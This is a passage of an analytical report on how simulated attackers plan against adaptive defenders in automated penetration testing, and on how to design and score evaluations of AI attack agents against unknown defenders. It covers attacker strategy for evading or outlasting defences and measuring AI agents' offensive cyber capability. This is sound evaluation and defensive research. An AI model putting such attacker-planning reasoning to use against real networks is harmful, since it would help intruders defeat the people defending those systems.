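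The single-machine problem comes from Sarraute and colleagues. The attacker starts without knowing the machine's operating system or which ports are open. Its scans are accurate, and an attack succeeds exactly when the machine has the operating system and ports it requires. The state count implies three operating systems and eight ports.

The data-theft problem comes from *Game Strategies in Network Security* (Lye and Wing, 2002), which models a university-style network with a web server, a file server and a workstation. The attacker takes over the web server, plants a program that records passwords, uses a password to get into the workstation and copies its data. In the original game, both sides could see the whole state of the network, but Schwartz and colleagues let the attacker see only whether its latest action had succeeded.

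| | Single machine | Data theft |
|---|---|---|
| Fewest actions needed | 1 | 5 |
| Actions to choose from | 20 | 8 |
| States, D-PenTesting | 3,072 | 128 |
| States, LD-PenTesting with ten values of d | 30,720 | 1,280 |
| Reward for reaching the goal | 9,000 | 999 |
| Defenders | None, random | None, random, POMDP-based |

The random defender picks an action at each step without observing anything, so it is live but not adaptive. The POMDP-based defender is adaptive. It can monitor the network for a small penalty, and it loses more the closer the attacker gets to the data. Monitoring works with probability 0.9, to allow for false alarms and missed attacks. The defender gets its policy by solving its own planning problem. Schwartz and colleagues could not build a POMDP-based defender for the single machine without changing the problem so much that comparison with the earlier work would have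 been pointless.

Each test consisted of 1,000 simulations of at most 100 steps, with the attacker moving first in each step. The attacker won if it reached its goal within the limit. The researchers also recorded the average discounted reward, which is higher for attackers that win quickly and waste few actions. D-PenTesting and LD-PenTesting both computed their policies without any information about the defender.

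The first experiments ran D-PenTesting with decay factors (d) from 0 to 0.95. In both problems, performance was roughly level from about 0.05 to 0.45 and then fell. With no defender in the data-theft problem, the attacker won every simulation at every d, but its reward dropped as d rose, slowly at first and faster above 0.5. Attackers with a high d discounted their knowledge so heavily that they kept repeating actions. On the single machine, those with d of 0.7 or more sometimes cycled through the same few actions until time ran out, even when none of those actions could work.

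The arithmetic predicts the drop near d = 0.5, where a yes/no fact loses all its value after one step. It is more surprising that performance was level below that point. An attacker with d = 0.05 treats a fact as 80% reliable after five steps, and one with d = 0.45 treats it as worthless after two or three, yet they did about equally well. This is probably because neither problem requires the attacker to remember much, since one can end in a single action and the other in five.

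Against the random and POMDP-based defenders, the two new attackers, D-PenTesting and LD-PenTesting, performed about equally well, and both clearly beat the older attacker that assumes a fixed network. D-PenTesting had an advantage, though, because Schwartz and colleagues gave it the decay factor that had worked best against each defender, for instance 0.2 against the random one in the data-theft problem and 0.45 against the POMDP-based one. LD-PenTesting's result is more impressive because it was not given a decay factor chosen this way.

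A wide range of values for d worked well, which makes learning easy, as the researchers point out, but also nearly unnecessary. An attacker that assumed d = 0.2 throughout should have done about as well as LD-PenTesting while using a tenth of the states. Most of the benefit came from raising d from zero to any moderate value. The experiments are therefore good evidence for planning with some decay, but only weak evidence for learning how much decay to assume.

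When nobody was defending, learning made LD-PenTesting earn slightly less than the other attackers, most noticeably in the longer data-theft problem, though its win rate was comparable. The true reaction rate was zero, but no attacker can establish that from a few checks that find no change. If it initially treats rates of 0 and 0.1 as equally likely, it needs 22 such checks to favour zero by ten to one, and the whole attack may be over in seven or eight actions. Meanwhile, it repeats steps to guard against changes that never come. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (2012) gives the general result that, on average, a learner can at best equal a planner that already knows the rules, and does so only in special cases, such as when it was certain of the right rules from the start.

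The random defender on the single machine helps the attacker about as often as it gets in the way. It has one action to open and one to close each of the eight ports, and it can also switch to any of the three operating systems or do nothing. If it always chooses among all 20 actions, it changes a given port about once in 20 steps, which matches the best-performing decay factor of 0.05. A port that starts closed then has a 99.4% chance of opening within 100 steps. No real security team opens ports at random, so an attacker that gains from waiting for this to happen has not overcome a defence.

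### Why the oracle did worse

Schwartz and colleagues added a stronger attacker, called Oracle-PenTesting, to the data-theft problem. It planned with full access to the POMDP-based defender's policy. During each simulation, it also saw the defender's next action before choosing its own.

Against the POMDP-based defender, the oracle earned more than D-PenTesting and LD-PenTesting, as expected, although both won 100% of their simulations. Against the random defender, the oracle earned less than either. It still had the correct next action, but its predictions after that were wrong because its plan assumed that the POMDP-based defender would make the later moves.

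An attacker that assumes the defender acts only after an alarm can plan three quiet steps and count on keeping its foothold. If the defender instead removes the foothold with probability 0.2 at every step, regardless of alarms, the foothold survives all three steps only 0.8³, or 51%, of the time. Seeing one move ahead helps the attacker choose its next step but doesn't reveal that the plan depends on a false assumption. An attacker using a decay factor assumes that any defender could disrupt it at any step, so its plan is never ideal for a particular defender but is seldom badly wrong.

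The researchers conclude that their attackers can be more robust than one designed to counter a specific defender. That conclusion is fair, but the name "oracle" overstates what the competing attacker knew, because it planned against the wrong defender policy. A true oracle for the random defender would have planned against random moves, and the experiment provides no evidence that D-PenTesting would beat it. The comparison also covers only one mismatch between the assumed policy and the actual one. Still, it matters for evaluators, because an AI agent trained against a single scripted defender could do very well when tested against that defender and poorly against a less sophisticated one.

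### What one number cannot describe

The decay rule assumes that changes to different properties are independent, but security teams tend to clean up in batches. In Lye and Wing's game, a single recovery action removes both the password-recording program and the compromised account, and returns the network to normal. Suppose an attacker keeps two footholds in case it loses one, and each has a probability d = 0.1 of being removed in a given step. If the removals are independent, the attacker loses both in the same step with probability 0.01. If the defender always removes them together, that probability is 0.1, so the second foothold is worth nothing as insurance, and an attacker that plans with the decay rule overvalues it.

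It also assumes the defender reacts equally fast everywhere. A company may fix its public web server within the hour and leave an old factory controller unchanged for years. With one shared d, an attacker that sees quick changes on the web server will expect them on the controller too and waste time rechecking it. Even the random defender, by the same count, changes the operating system about once in ten steps and each port about once in 20, though this difference is small compared with those on real networks.

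A fixed d also simplifies timing, because the defender is no closer to acting after nine steps of investigation than it was at the start. A defender with d = 0.1 takes ten steps on average, the same as a team that always investigates for exactly ten steps and then acts. However, an attack that needs seven undisturbed steps always succeeds against the team, but gets through undisturbed only 0.9⁷, or 48%, of the time against the defender with d = 0.1. Schwartz and colleagues chose their rule as the simplest member of a larger family, Markovian arrival processes. Other members of this family could describe a defender that gets closer to acting as it investigates, but they have more parameters to learn.

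Another problem is that Schwartz and colleagues describe the defender's active move as a patch that nullifies the attacker's work, but their equation lets a property change in either direction. This is harmless for a port. In the data-theft problem, however, the properties are stages of the attack, such as having control of the workstation, and the equation lets an untouched stage switch from "not reached" to "reached" with probability d. An attacker using the equation as written would therefore plan for a defender who sometimes gives it control of the next machine. The remedy would be to use one probability for losing a stage and another, probably zero, for being given one.

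The most serious gap is that d is the same whether the attacker is noisy, careful or absent. LD-PenTesting therefore learns how often the network changes, not how quickly someone responds to an intrusion. Human testers slow down to avoid detection, but an attacker in this model gains nothing by going slowly and only gives its knowledge more time to decay. The single decay factor also treats changes made by ordinary users, such as a member of staff switching off a laptop, as if the defender had made them. *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2025) includes these users, called clients, as a third kind of actor because their behaviour affects what both attacker and defender observe.

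An attacker can also mistake a watchful defender for a slow one, because a defender may notice an intruder and deliberately leave the network alone. In *Foureye* (2021), a game-theoretic study of deception, the defender lets attackers stay in the system to collect intelligence about them. An LD-PenTesting attacker in that position would see only quiet checks. If it started with equal weights on 0.1 and 0.4, ten quiet checks would reduce the weight on the fast defender to under 2%.

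The defender also can't do much about an attacker it has found. In the abstract on the conference's website, Schwartz and colleagues called active defence "counter-attacks", but in the model these only alter the network. The defender can't lock the attacker out for good, trace it or call the police. *A Unified Modeling Framework for Automated Penetration Testing* (2025) lists kinds of action that the model lacks, including cancelling suspicious sessions and tracing an intruder's address. A modeller could treat such actions as the end of the attack. Schwartz and colleagues mention that the rewards could discourage an attacker from getting caught, but that would again penalise risky actions rather than treat getting caught as an event with consequences.

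This matters for interpreting the 100% win rate. The attacker won all 1,000 simulations, so its true win rate against that defender is very probably above 99.7%, and the problem is the time limit rather than chance. By Lye and Wing's probabilities, an undisturbed attacker needs about seven actions on average to steal the data, and it has 100, enough for 14 attempts. Suppose a defender stops each attempt independently with probability 0.8. The attacker then succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.8¹⁴, or about 96%. If the same defender evicted the attacker after the first failed attempt, the attacker's chance of success would be only 20%. A defender that can undo the attacker's actions but can't end the attack will therefore look weak when the attacker has time for many attempts.

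Lye and Wing's solution shows how much a greater risk of countermeasures can change an attacker's choices. Once their attacker controls the web server, it can either deface the website and leave, or stay and go after the data. Leaving aside the option of doing nothing, it should deface the site and leave 77% of the time, because the administrator may detect it and take countermeasures if it stays.

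### Two further claims

LD-PenTesting's transition rule gives probability zero to any change in d, so it still assumes that the defender's behaviour is stationary, meaning that its rate of action stays the same over time. The attacker can update its belief about d, but it always treats its whole history as evidence about one constant. Schwartz and colleagues write that LD-PenTesting relaxes the stationarity requirement, because the attacker learns during the attack and its policy already contains a response to every belief about d it might hold. Both points are true, but the conclusion is too strong.

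An attacker can be slow to notice that a defender has sped up. Suppose the attacker starts with equal weights on d = 0.1 and d = 0.4, and the defender behaves exactly as d = 0.1 predicts for 20 checks, two of which find a change and 18 of which don't. The weight on 0.4 falls to about 1%. The security team then arrives for work, and the rate jumps to 0.4. On average, the attacker needs about 15 more checks before it considers the two rates equally likely. At two steps per check, it relies on outdated information for 30 of its 100 steps.

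Better tools for this already existed. *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (2007) describes a method that allows for a fixed chance, at every step, that a new pattern has replaced the old one. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) describes hidden-mode models, in which the environment switches at random among a few modes, each with its own rules. With the same two decay factors and a 5% chance of a switch before each check, the weight on d = 0.4 never drops below about 9%, however long the quiet spell, and two changes in a row raise it to 72%. Under the fixed-d rule, after the same 20 checks, two changes in a row raise it only to 15%. However, an attacker using the switching rule would also be more likely to suspect a switch when none has happened.

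*Multi-Agent Informational Learning Processes* (2020) argues that hidden modes fit poorly when the other side is also learning, because the number of possible modes becomes huge and the other side may change its strategy constantly. So although LD-PenTesting removes the need to know a constant rate in advance, it does not cover a defender that changes its rate, let alone one that does so in response to the attacker.

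Schwartz and colleagues also claim that their simple defender model can handle honeypots, which are decoy machines that a defender sets up to attract and expose intruders. This requires the attacker to have a non-zero probability of identifying a honeypot. They say a suitable penalty for entering one would then lead the attacker to avoid them. They did not test this claim, since neither of their two problems contained a honeypot.

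This condition can hold even when the attacker learns almost nothing from a scan that finds nothing suspicious. Suppose 20% of machines are honeypots, and a scan recognises a honeypot one time in ten and never mistakes a real machine for one. After a scan finds nothing suspicious, the probability that the machine is a honeypot falls only from 20% to 18.4%. If a real machine is worth 100, the attacker should enter every unflagged machine when the penalty for entering a honeypot is below about 444, and it will then enter nine out of ten honeypots. Above 444, it should enter no unflagged machines, so it gives up the real ones too. Changing the penalty changes how cautious the attacker is, but it needs good observations to avoid honeypots without also avoiding real machines.

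Repeating a scan doesn't help the attacker spot the decoy in either Sarraute and colleagues' model or the single-machine problem, because a scan of an unchanged machine always returns the same answer. The penalty argument also depends on a fixed chance of recognition that the modeller can specify, and some newer decoys don't have one. For example, the defender in *AgentSnare* (2026) builds new decoys during the attack, based on what the attacker has done and seen so far.

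### From simulated planners to real attackers

This result is encouraging for planning because a very crude model of the defender was enough to make an attacker much better at coping with change, even without an accurate value of d. It supports the view that a planner should expect its knowledge to go out of date, even when it knows almost nothing about the defender.

None of this measures a real attacker. Schwartz and colleagues' attackers began with a complete list of possible states, actions and success probabilities, and the simulator followed that list except for the defender's moves. A human intruder or an AI agent has to discover these possibilities, and may never estimate the rate of change, or may estimate it and fail to act on it. The decay factors, like most numbers in these models, are assumptions, so nobody knows whether real defenders fall inside the range where the attackers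 did well. A step also has no fixed length, so d = 0.1 could mean a change every ten minutes or every ten days, depending on how fast the attacker works. An AI agent that acts ten times as fast as a human faces roughly a tenth of the decay per action from the same security team.

In his doctoral thesis, *Towards Scalable Planning in Partially Observable, Multi-Agent Environments*, Schwartz later replaced the single rate with a set of possible behaviours. His planner assigns probabilities to several types of opponent and adapts as its observations indicate which one it is facing. He proved that the planner converges to the best solution given enough computation, provided that its model of the other agents is accurate. That guarantee no longer applies if the defender's behaviour is not in the set.

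## What changes when the defender reasons about the attacker?

LD-PenTesting treats the defender's speed as fixed, so it can estimate that speed a little better with every check. A defender that studies the attacker has no fixed speed to estimate, because its next move depends on what the attacker has done. An example with only two routes into a network shows the problem.

### A game with two paths

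Suppose an attacker can take path X or path Y, and the defender has enough staff to watch only one of them during each attempt. Neither side sees the other's choice beforehand. The attacker's chance of success is:

| | Defender watches X | Defender watches Y |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker takes X | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Attacker takes Y | 0.6 | 0.1 |

Against a defender who always watches Y, the best attacker always takes X and succeeds 90% of the time.

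A defender that reacts will move its staff to X after some attacks there, cutting the attacker's success rate to 0.2. The attacker then switches to Y and has a success rate of 0.6 until the defender follows, which cuts it to 0.1, and the attacker returns to X. If these four stages last equally long, the defender watches X half the time. An attacker that assumes this proportion is fixed will calculate a success rate of 0.55 for X and 0.35 for Y, and always attack X. The defender will then always watch X, and the attacker will succeed in 20% of attempts instead of the expected 55%. Collecting more data in the same way wouldn't help, because the defender's 50% rate was a response to the attacker's own earlier moves.

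Instead, the attacker can choose at random, with probabilities the defender can't exploit. If it takes X with probability p, its success rate is 0.2p + 0.6(1 − p) when the defender watches X and 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) when the defender watches Y. Both rates are about 0.43 when p = 5/12. Similarly, if the defender watches X with probability 2/3, the attacker's success rate is 0.43 on either path. Neither side can then do better by changing only its own probabilities, so this pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium, and 0.43 is the value of the game.

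The defender's mixture works only if the attacker can't see which path is guarded. Otherwise, the defender's best option is to always guard X, and the attacker takes Y and succeeds 60% of the time.

An evaluator can also misread a score of 0.43. Against a defender who watches X two times in three, an attacker that always takes X gets the same score as the attacker that mixes, but its success rate drops to 0.2 as soon as the defender notices the pattern.

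### Beliefs about beliefs

A stochastic game extends this to an attack with many steps. The game has a set of states, both sides choose an action in each state, and the two actions together determine the probabilities of the next state and each side's reward. Lye and Wing's model of a university network, which first appeared in 2002 and in a journal in 2005, is a game of this kind. When one side's gain is the other's loss, the game is zero-sum, and the Bellman equation needs only one change:

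V(s) = val [ r(s, a, d) + γ Σₛ′ T(s, a, d, s′) V(s′) ]

Here a is the attacker's action and d is the defender's. "val" means solving a small table like the one above for each state, whereas a lone planner would take the maximum over its own actions.

This equation assumes that both sides see the state. In a partially observable stochastic game (POSG), each side receives only its own observations, so its policy must depend on its own history of actions and observations. The defender's next move depends on which alerts it has seen, so the attacker needs probabilities for the defender's history as well as for the state of the network. If the defender chooses between two actions at each step and sees either an alert or nothing, there are four possible combinations of action and observation per step, and about a million possible histories after ten steps.

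The defender's move also depends on what it expects the attacker to do. In an interactive POMDP, which Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi introduced in 2005, each hidden state includes a description of the network and a model of the other side. That model can include the other side's own beliefs, so the attacker can have beliefs about the defender's beliefs about the attacker, and so on without end. In practice, the modeller limits this nesting to a fixed number of levels and assumes that the lowest-level player doesn't model its opponent.

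The choice of level greatly affects the outcome of the two-path game. Suppose a level-0 defender watches X because it is the more dangerous path to leave open. A level-1 attacker expects this, takes Y and gets 0.6. A level-2 defender expects that attacker and watches Y, so a level-3 attacker takes X and gets 0.9. But against the level-0 defender, the level-3 attacker gets only 0.2, a third of what the level-1 attacker gets. The attacker needs to be exactly one level above the defender, and it usually has no way of knowing the defender's level.

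An equilibrium avoids the regress by requiring each side's strategy to be the best reply to the other's, but finding one is slow. Hammar, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Security Response through Online Learning with Adaptive Conjectures*, tried standard methods on a simulated network of 64 servers. One took about 80 hours to get close to an equilibrium, and another, which searches for near-exact solutions, didn't converge. Their own method was much faster because it looks for a weaker solution. But its computing time rose from about 7 minutes to 137 when the defender had to consider eight possibilities instead of two for how far ahead the attacker plans.

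### A list of possible defenders

Using a finite list of defender types, as Schwartz did after the decay factor, requires less computation. Each type is a complete policy that maps the defender's past actions and observations to probabilities for its next action, so a type can be adaptive. One type might always watch Y, while another watches whichever path the attacker used last.

Suppose the attacker gives these two types equal probability, took X on its previous attempt, and now takes X again and fails. That failure had probability 0.1 under the first type and 0.8 under the second, so the probability of the second type rises to 8/9. The attacker should now switch to Y, which succeeds with probability 0.54, compared with 0.28 for X. If the defender does follow the last attack, the attacker can succeed 75% of the time by alternating between the paths, because it always takes the one the defender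 isn't watching.

*Combining a Meta-Policy and Monte-Carlo Planning for Scalable Type-Based Reasoning* (Schwartz, Kurniawati and Hutter, 2023) describes a planner that holds a large sample of guesses, each consisting of a state and the other player's history and type. Before every move, the planner simulates many futures from these guesses. After the move, it keeps the guesses that agree with what it observed. To avoid wasting time on poor moves, it first plays its candidate policies against each type, 1,000 times per pairing, and uses the average results to guide the search.

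From the start, the planner knows the rules of the environment, the complete list of types and the probability of each type. The types can react to what the planner does, but they don't form beliefs about its reasoning, so the regress of each side reasoning about the other's reasoning stops there.

The tests used small grid worlds for driving, pursuit and hunting, with four or five types in most experiments and 15 in some. With up to 20 seconds to plan each move, the planner matched a benchmark in two of the environments. The benchmark was given the other player's type and used the best reply on the list. The probability the planner assigned to the correct type generally rose during an episode. This is good evidence that learning a type can work even when the player sees little of its opponent. However, none of the tests involved a computer network, and every opponent came from the list the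 planner already had. The researchers left opponents outside the list to future work.

### Choosing when to respond

Another simplification limits what each side can decide. *Learning Intrusion Prevention Policies through Optimal Stopping* (Hammar and Stadler, 2022) treats intrusion response as an optimal stopping problem, in which the only decision is when to act. The defender's single response is to block the network's gateway, which ends any intrusion but also cuts off every legitimate user. At each step, the defender sees the numbers of severe alerts, milder warnings and login attempts, and updates its probability that an intruder is inside. The best policy is to block the gateway once the evidence crosses a threshold.

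The attacker in that model doesn't adapt. At each step it has a 0.2 probability of starting its attack, and it then follows a fixed sequence. The defender is therefore learning about a fixed opponent, much as the attacker does in LD-PenTesting.

In Hammar and Stadler (2023), *Learning Near-Optimal Intrusion Responses Against Dynamic Attackers*, the attacker chooses when to start and when to leave. The defender now has seven responses, which it must take in order, from revoking user certificates to blocking the gateway. Each response raises the chance per step that the intrusion ends. If b is the defender's probability that an intrusion is under way and l is the number of responses it has left, its best reply to any given attacker is:

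respond if and only if b ≥ α_l

The threshold α_l is lowest at the start and highest for the final response, because a false alarm at that point shuts out everyone. The result requires larger alert counts to be stronger evidence of an intrusion, which was almost always true in the researchers' measurements. The attacker also uses thresholds, staying out while the defender is likely to respond and leaving if a response becomes likely during the intrusion.

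The attacker did best when the defender put the probability of an intrusion at about 25%. At 50% the defender would be more uncertain but also closer to its thresholds, and it might use up its responses before the attacker got started.

The researchers used fictitious self-play to find both strategies. In each round, each side learns a best reply to the other's average behaviour so far and adds that reply to its own average. The simulator drew its alert counts from 23,000 half-minute steps on an emulated network of 31 devices, which ran real software and intrusion detection. The researchers then tested the strategies on that network. Two fixed defences did worse as the attacker improved, while the trained defender did better. Intrusions lasted about two steps on average against the trained defender and three against a fixed rule based on Snort, a widely used detection system.

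Scoring defenders only by how well they stop attacks can be misleading. A rule that responded to every alert kept the average intrusion close to zero steps, but only by blocking nearly all traffic, usually before any attack had begun.

The attacker in this model is less adaptive than "dynamic" suggests, because it controls the timing but, once inside, draws its commands at random from a fixed list. It also sees everything, including the defender's alerts and past actions, so it can calculate the defender's belief exactly, which removes the regress on the attacker's side. This assumption is sensible for designing a defence, but it overstates the danger from an attacker that can't read the alerts. In a zero-sum game, extra information can't reduce what the attacker achieves at equilibrium, because the attacker could ignore it. The model's result is therefore an upper limit on what a less informed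 attacker with the same options could achieve at equilibrium.

### Attackers and defenders trained together

Self-play can also run in general-purpose simulators. CyberBattleSim, which Microsoft released in 2021, and CybORG, from Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, provide abstract networks in which programs learn to attack or defend. The designers supply the networks, the available actions and their probabilities of success. Much of the work with these simulators still trains only one side. CyberBattleSim's basic defender detects and repairs machines with preset probabilities, and CybORG's early public competitions asked entrants to train defenders against scripted attackers.

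When both sides learn, their strategies can cycle, as in the two-path game. In a simulation by Hammar and colleagues, each side repeatedly learned the best reply to the other's latest strategy, and the defender's costs rose and fell without settling. A tester who stops such training at an arbitrary moment gets an attacker that suits the latest defender but may do badly against the previous one. In fictitious self-play, where the attacker replies to the defender's average behaviour, the attacker still chooses X or Y with certainty in most rounds. Its average over all rounds approaches 5/12, so the tester should keep this average rather than the final version.

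Hammar and Stadler measured how far their strategies were from equilibrium by their exploitability, the total that the two sides could gain by switching to best replies. In the two-path game, an attacker that always takes X and a defender that watches X two times in three have an exploitability of 0.23, because the defender could cut the attacker's success from 0.43 to 0.2. The score of 0.43 alone doesn't reveal this weakness. In a large game, though, the best replies also come from a training program, so a low exploitability may only mean that the program failed to find a weakness. Exploitability also can't account for tactics that the simulator doesn't include.

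### A game inside each machine

*MEGA-PT* (Ge and Zhu, 2024) reduces the computation needed by splitting the network into one small game per machine. In each game, the attacker chooses among techniques such as scanning or requesting more rights, and the defender grants or refuses the requests. A Markov decision process connects the machines and gives the value of reaching each one. The method solves the small games, updates the machines' values and repeats until the results stop changing. If an administrator changes one machine, they need to rebuild only that machine's game, although values across the network may also change.

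The researchers used this "meta-game" to compare a fixed defence with a defender that plans for the attacker's best reply. They simulated a network of five machines and three attackers, whose attempts to move between machines succeeded with a probability of 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8. The public web server had a positive risk score against the two stronger attackers under the fixed defence, but a score of zero against all three under the planned defence.

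Some attacks may still succeed despite that zero. The score is the attacker's expected reward, with negative values counted as zero, and the attacker incurs a penalty of 15 each time it fails to move on. A score of zero therefore means that these penalties equal or outweigh the rewards from its successes on average. The defender's payoff is the attacker's with the sign reversed, so refusing a legitimate user carries no penalty. This makes a strict defence look better than it would in an office. Ge and Zhu also assume that the modeller knows the network's layout, every small game and the attacker's skill.

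### When the true defender is not on the list

The malware NotPetya, which spread around the world in 2017, was built to destroy data. Security researchers first took it for a version of the ransomware Petya, and many organisations responded as they would to ordinary ransomware. Hammar and colleagues use the case to show how a wrong model of the opponent can delay an effective response.

Bayesian updating doesn't correct this kind of mistake, because it can only move probability among the possibilities on the list. Suppose the attacker in the two-path game believes that the defender watches X either 10% or 40% of the time, and considers the two types equally likely. The true figure is 80%. After each attempt, the attacker finds out which path the defender was watching, and in ten attempts it was X eight times. The odds in favour of the 40% type are now about 29,000 to 1, so the attacker takes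 X, expecting to succeed 62% of the time. It succeeds 34% of the time, but would have succeeded 50% of the time on Y.

The attacker is nearly certain and still wrong, much like the oracle attacker that planned against the wrong defender. It could have noticed the error, because even the 40% type would produce eight or more such results in ten only about 1% of the time. Comparing the types with each other doesn't reveal the error, so the attacker also has to check whether the type it considers most likely fits the evidence.

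Hammar and colleagues studied players that may assign zero probability to the true model from the start. Each player updates its beliefs, draws one model from them, plans a few steps ahead as if that model were true, then repeats. The researchers proved that if the true conditions stay fixed, beliefs concentrate on the models that best fit the observations. In one simulation, each attempt to take over a server was certain to succeed, but the defender considered only success probabilities from 0 to 0.8. Its belief still settled on the best fit in that range. If both players' behaviour also settles, they reach a Berk-Nash equilibrium, in which each side does the best it can with beliefs that fit the observations as well as its available models allow. Neither side then has a reason to change, even though both can have wrong beliefs.

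A defender can settle on the best-fitting belief and still perform poorly. In other simulations, the defender performed worse as its belief moved further from the truth. When the number of users on the network changed at every step, its beliefs didn't settle at all. The method did well on an emulated version of the network, where it adapted to a sudden change in alert patterns. But that test was easier than the theory suggests, because the attacker followed a fixed strategy and the defender was considering only the two alert patterns that occurred. The test is evidence that the method can switch between known possibilities, but it doesn't show how the method would handle an unknown one on a running network.

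*Belief-State Engine* (2026), which adds a formal belief to agents built on language models, states that when the model is outright wrong, "none of the guarantees survive". But losing a guarantee doesn't always mean performing badly. *Gather or Act?* (2026) tested an aid that helps defenders of industrial systems decide whether to investigate further or respond. It distorted the beliefs used to train the aid by giving the evidence too much or too little weight, or shifting the starting odds by a factor of about 2.7. Across all decisions, moderate errors did no measurable harm, though one shift in the odds did significant harm on a set of harder cases. Committing to a single explanation was also significantly worse by the paper's main measure. An attacker with a rough list of defender types may therefore do reasonably well if it keeps some doubt, but the same errors could matter more against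 a defender who is looking for them.

### Is the worst case the right case?

Worst-case reasoning doesn't require probabilities for the defender types. The attacker that takes path X five times in twelve succeeds 43% of the time against every defender who watches one path at a time, including defenders nobody has thought of. Worst-case reasoning is therefore useful when the list of types may be incomplete. It also suits repeated attacks, because a defender who is predictable today may adapt by next month.

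Real defenders are not optimal. Some watch the wrong path for years, and the response to NotPetya shows that capable organisations can misread an attack. Against a defender who always watches Y, the cautious mixture earns only 0.43, while always taking X earns 0.9. Suppose the defender either always watches Y or quickly learns to watch whichever path the attacker prefers. Always taking X then beats the mixture if the probability that the defender always watches Y exceeds one third, even if a defender who learns would hold the attacker to 0.2 from the first attempt.

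I think this reply shows that the worst-case score is a poor forecast, but the score can still serve as a guarantee. It measures how often an attacker should succeed against even the strongest defender in the stated set. Most organisations have weaker defences, so using it to estimate typical success would understate the danger to them. An evaluator also needs results against ordinary defenders, and how to combine the two kinds of result is a question of test design.

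The worst case also depends on what the defender is allowed to do. In the two-path game, the defender can watch only one path, which is why the attacker gets 0.43. A defender who can disconnect the whole network without penalty reduces every attacker's score to zero, as the rule that responded to every alert nearly did. A worst-case score is therefore informative only if the evaluator limits how much disruption the defender may cause.

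## How should a test against an unknown defender be designed and scored?

An evaluator who doesn't know which defender an attacker will meet still has to choose what to estimate. The choice should come before any testing, because it can decide which agent looks more dangerous. If p(A, δ) is the success rate of agent A against defender δ, with the network and budget fixed, the evaluator can aim for any of these:

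- success against a named defender, p(A, δ)
- the average over a stated mix of defenders, Σ w(δ) p(A, δ), where w(δ) is the weight of each defender and the weights add up to 1
- the worst-case score, which is the lowest p(A, δ) in a stated set of defenders

### How the score changes the ranking

Suppose agent A does very well against one defender and badly against another, while agent B does equally well against both.

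| | Defender 1 | Defender 2 | Even mix | 80% Defender 1 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.1 |
| Agent B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The agents tie on an even mix of defenders. A scores higher whenever Defender 1 makes up more than half of the mix, but B has the better worst-case score whatever the mix.

A bank that wants to know about its own security team needs the success rate against that team. A government estimating how many companies a new model would breach needs an average weighted to reflect the companies that attackers go after, which may not be typical because attackers look for easy targets. The worst-case score suits someone who needs the guarantee discussed earlier, but it describes the worst case for the attacker. An official who fears that a model could do serious damage somewhere should look at the highest rate in the table,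 and by that measure A is the more alarming agent. Since readers need different weights, an evaluator should publish the rate for every defender as well as any summary.

An attacker that could recognise its opponent might behave like A against Defender 1 and like B against Defender 2, and average 0.7 on an even mix. The extra 0.2 comes from knowing the defender. A tester who tells the agent in advance which defender it faces gives it this advantage, so the test report should state what the agent knew.

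### Matched runs

A tester can measure a defender's effect by running the same agent on the same network with and without the defender, keeping the tools, instructions, starting point and budget the same. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues have compared ranges with and without AI defenders.

Pairing runs with and without a defender makes the comparison more sensitive. Suppose a tester builds 20 variants of a network and runs the agent on each one twice, once undefended and once defended. The agent succeeds on 16 variants without the defender and on nine of those 16 with it. Seven results changed, all in the defender's favour. If the defender made no difference, each change would be equally likely to go either way, and the chance of all seven going the same way would be 2 × 0.5⁷, or 1.6%. Treating the same results as two unrelated groups of 20 gives a less convincing 4.8%, because it ignores that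 some variants are harder than others.

A program can generate the variants by recombining weaknesses, but Ghanem warned that generated ranges tend to lose coherence. In a real network, a document in one department may reveal how another department's systems work, and a generator rarely produces clues like that.

The defender should also be tested with no attacker, to measure how many alerts it raises on an ordinary day and how often it locks out legitimate users. A success rate doesn't measure either. The tester also has to decide whether the defender remembers earlier runs. If it does, the runs are not independent and their order matters, but without memory the test leaves out the learning that makes repeated attacks harder.

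### Separating hardening, detection and response

A network can resist an attack because its settings are strong, because someone notices the attack, or because someone stops it in time. One success rate mixes these up. A tester can start to separate them by varying the settings and the defender independently, which might give success rates like these:

| | Nobody responding | Security team responding |
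|---|---|---|
| Ordinary settings | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Hardened settings | 0.6 | 0.1 |

In this invented example, hardening lowers the attacker's success by 30 points when nobody responds and by 40 when a team does, perhaps because a slower attack gives the team more time. A tester who measured hardening only without a team would underestimate its effect with one. Zero Energy, AISI's hardened range, belongs in the bottom left cell (hardened, no team), so its results don't measure how much the same settings would lower the attacker's success with a team on duty.

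To separate detection from response, a test needs another condition in which a monitor records alerts but nobody acts on them. If an attacker reaches its goal three hours after the first alert, a team that evicts intruders within two hours of an alert would probably have stopped it, while a team that needs four hours would not. One batch of these runs therefore gives a rough estimate of the attacker's success rate for any response time. It is only rough because an evicted attacker might have found another way back in. This condition is a proposal, though Ghanem wanted AISI's ranges to include defensive tools realistic enough to show whether an agent sets them off.

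### Held-back defenders, budgets and starting points

Developers usually adjust an agent's prompts and tools until it does well. If they do this against the same defenders later used to score it, the score partly reflects those adjustments. A test should therefore include defenders that were not used in development. These should differ in kind from the development defenders, because a defender that runs the same script with slightly different timing is hardly new. Simon and colleagues held out networks in a similar way, and their attacker failed badly on new ones after training on only four. Live tests could hold out defenders as well. This works only while those defenders stay private, and Ghanem noted that solutions to public hacking puzzles leak online because players like to publish them.

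The defender needs preparation comparable to the attacker's. If a team tunes the attacker for three months and someone writes the defender in a week, the attacker will probably win, but the result will reflect the difference in effort as much as the attacker's ability.

Fixed budgets matter more when there is a defender, because elapsed time can then affect the result. On an undefended range, a limit on tokens or money is enough, since it makes no difference whether a run takes one hour or 20. A live defender works in real time, so an agent on faster hardware gets more done before the defender reacts. The tester should therefore fix both the tokens and the hours, and ideally publish success at several budgets. The budget also covers whether a person may help the agent. According to Help Net Security, AISI said a human steering the agent could improve on its Zero Energy results, but AISI did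 not measure how much the models could help a human attacker.

The starting point can change the score as much as the budget can. The faulty router in Zero Energy put the models further inside the network than AISI had planned, though still without a password. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that the next version will test two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside.

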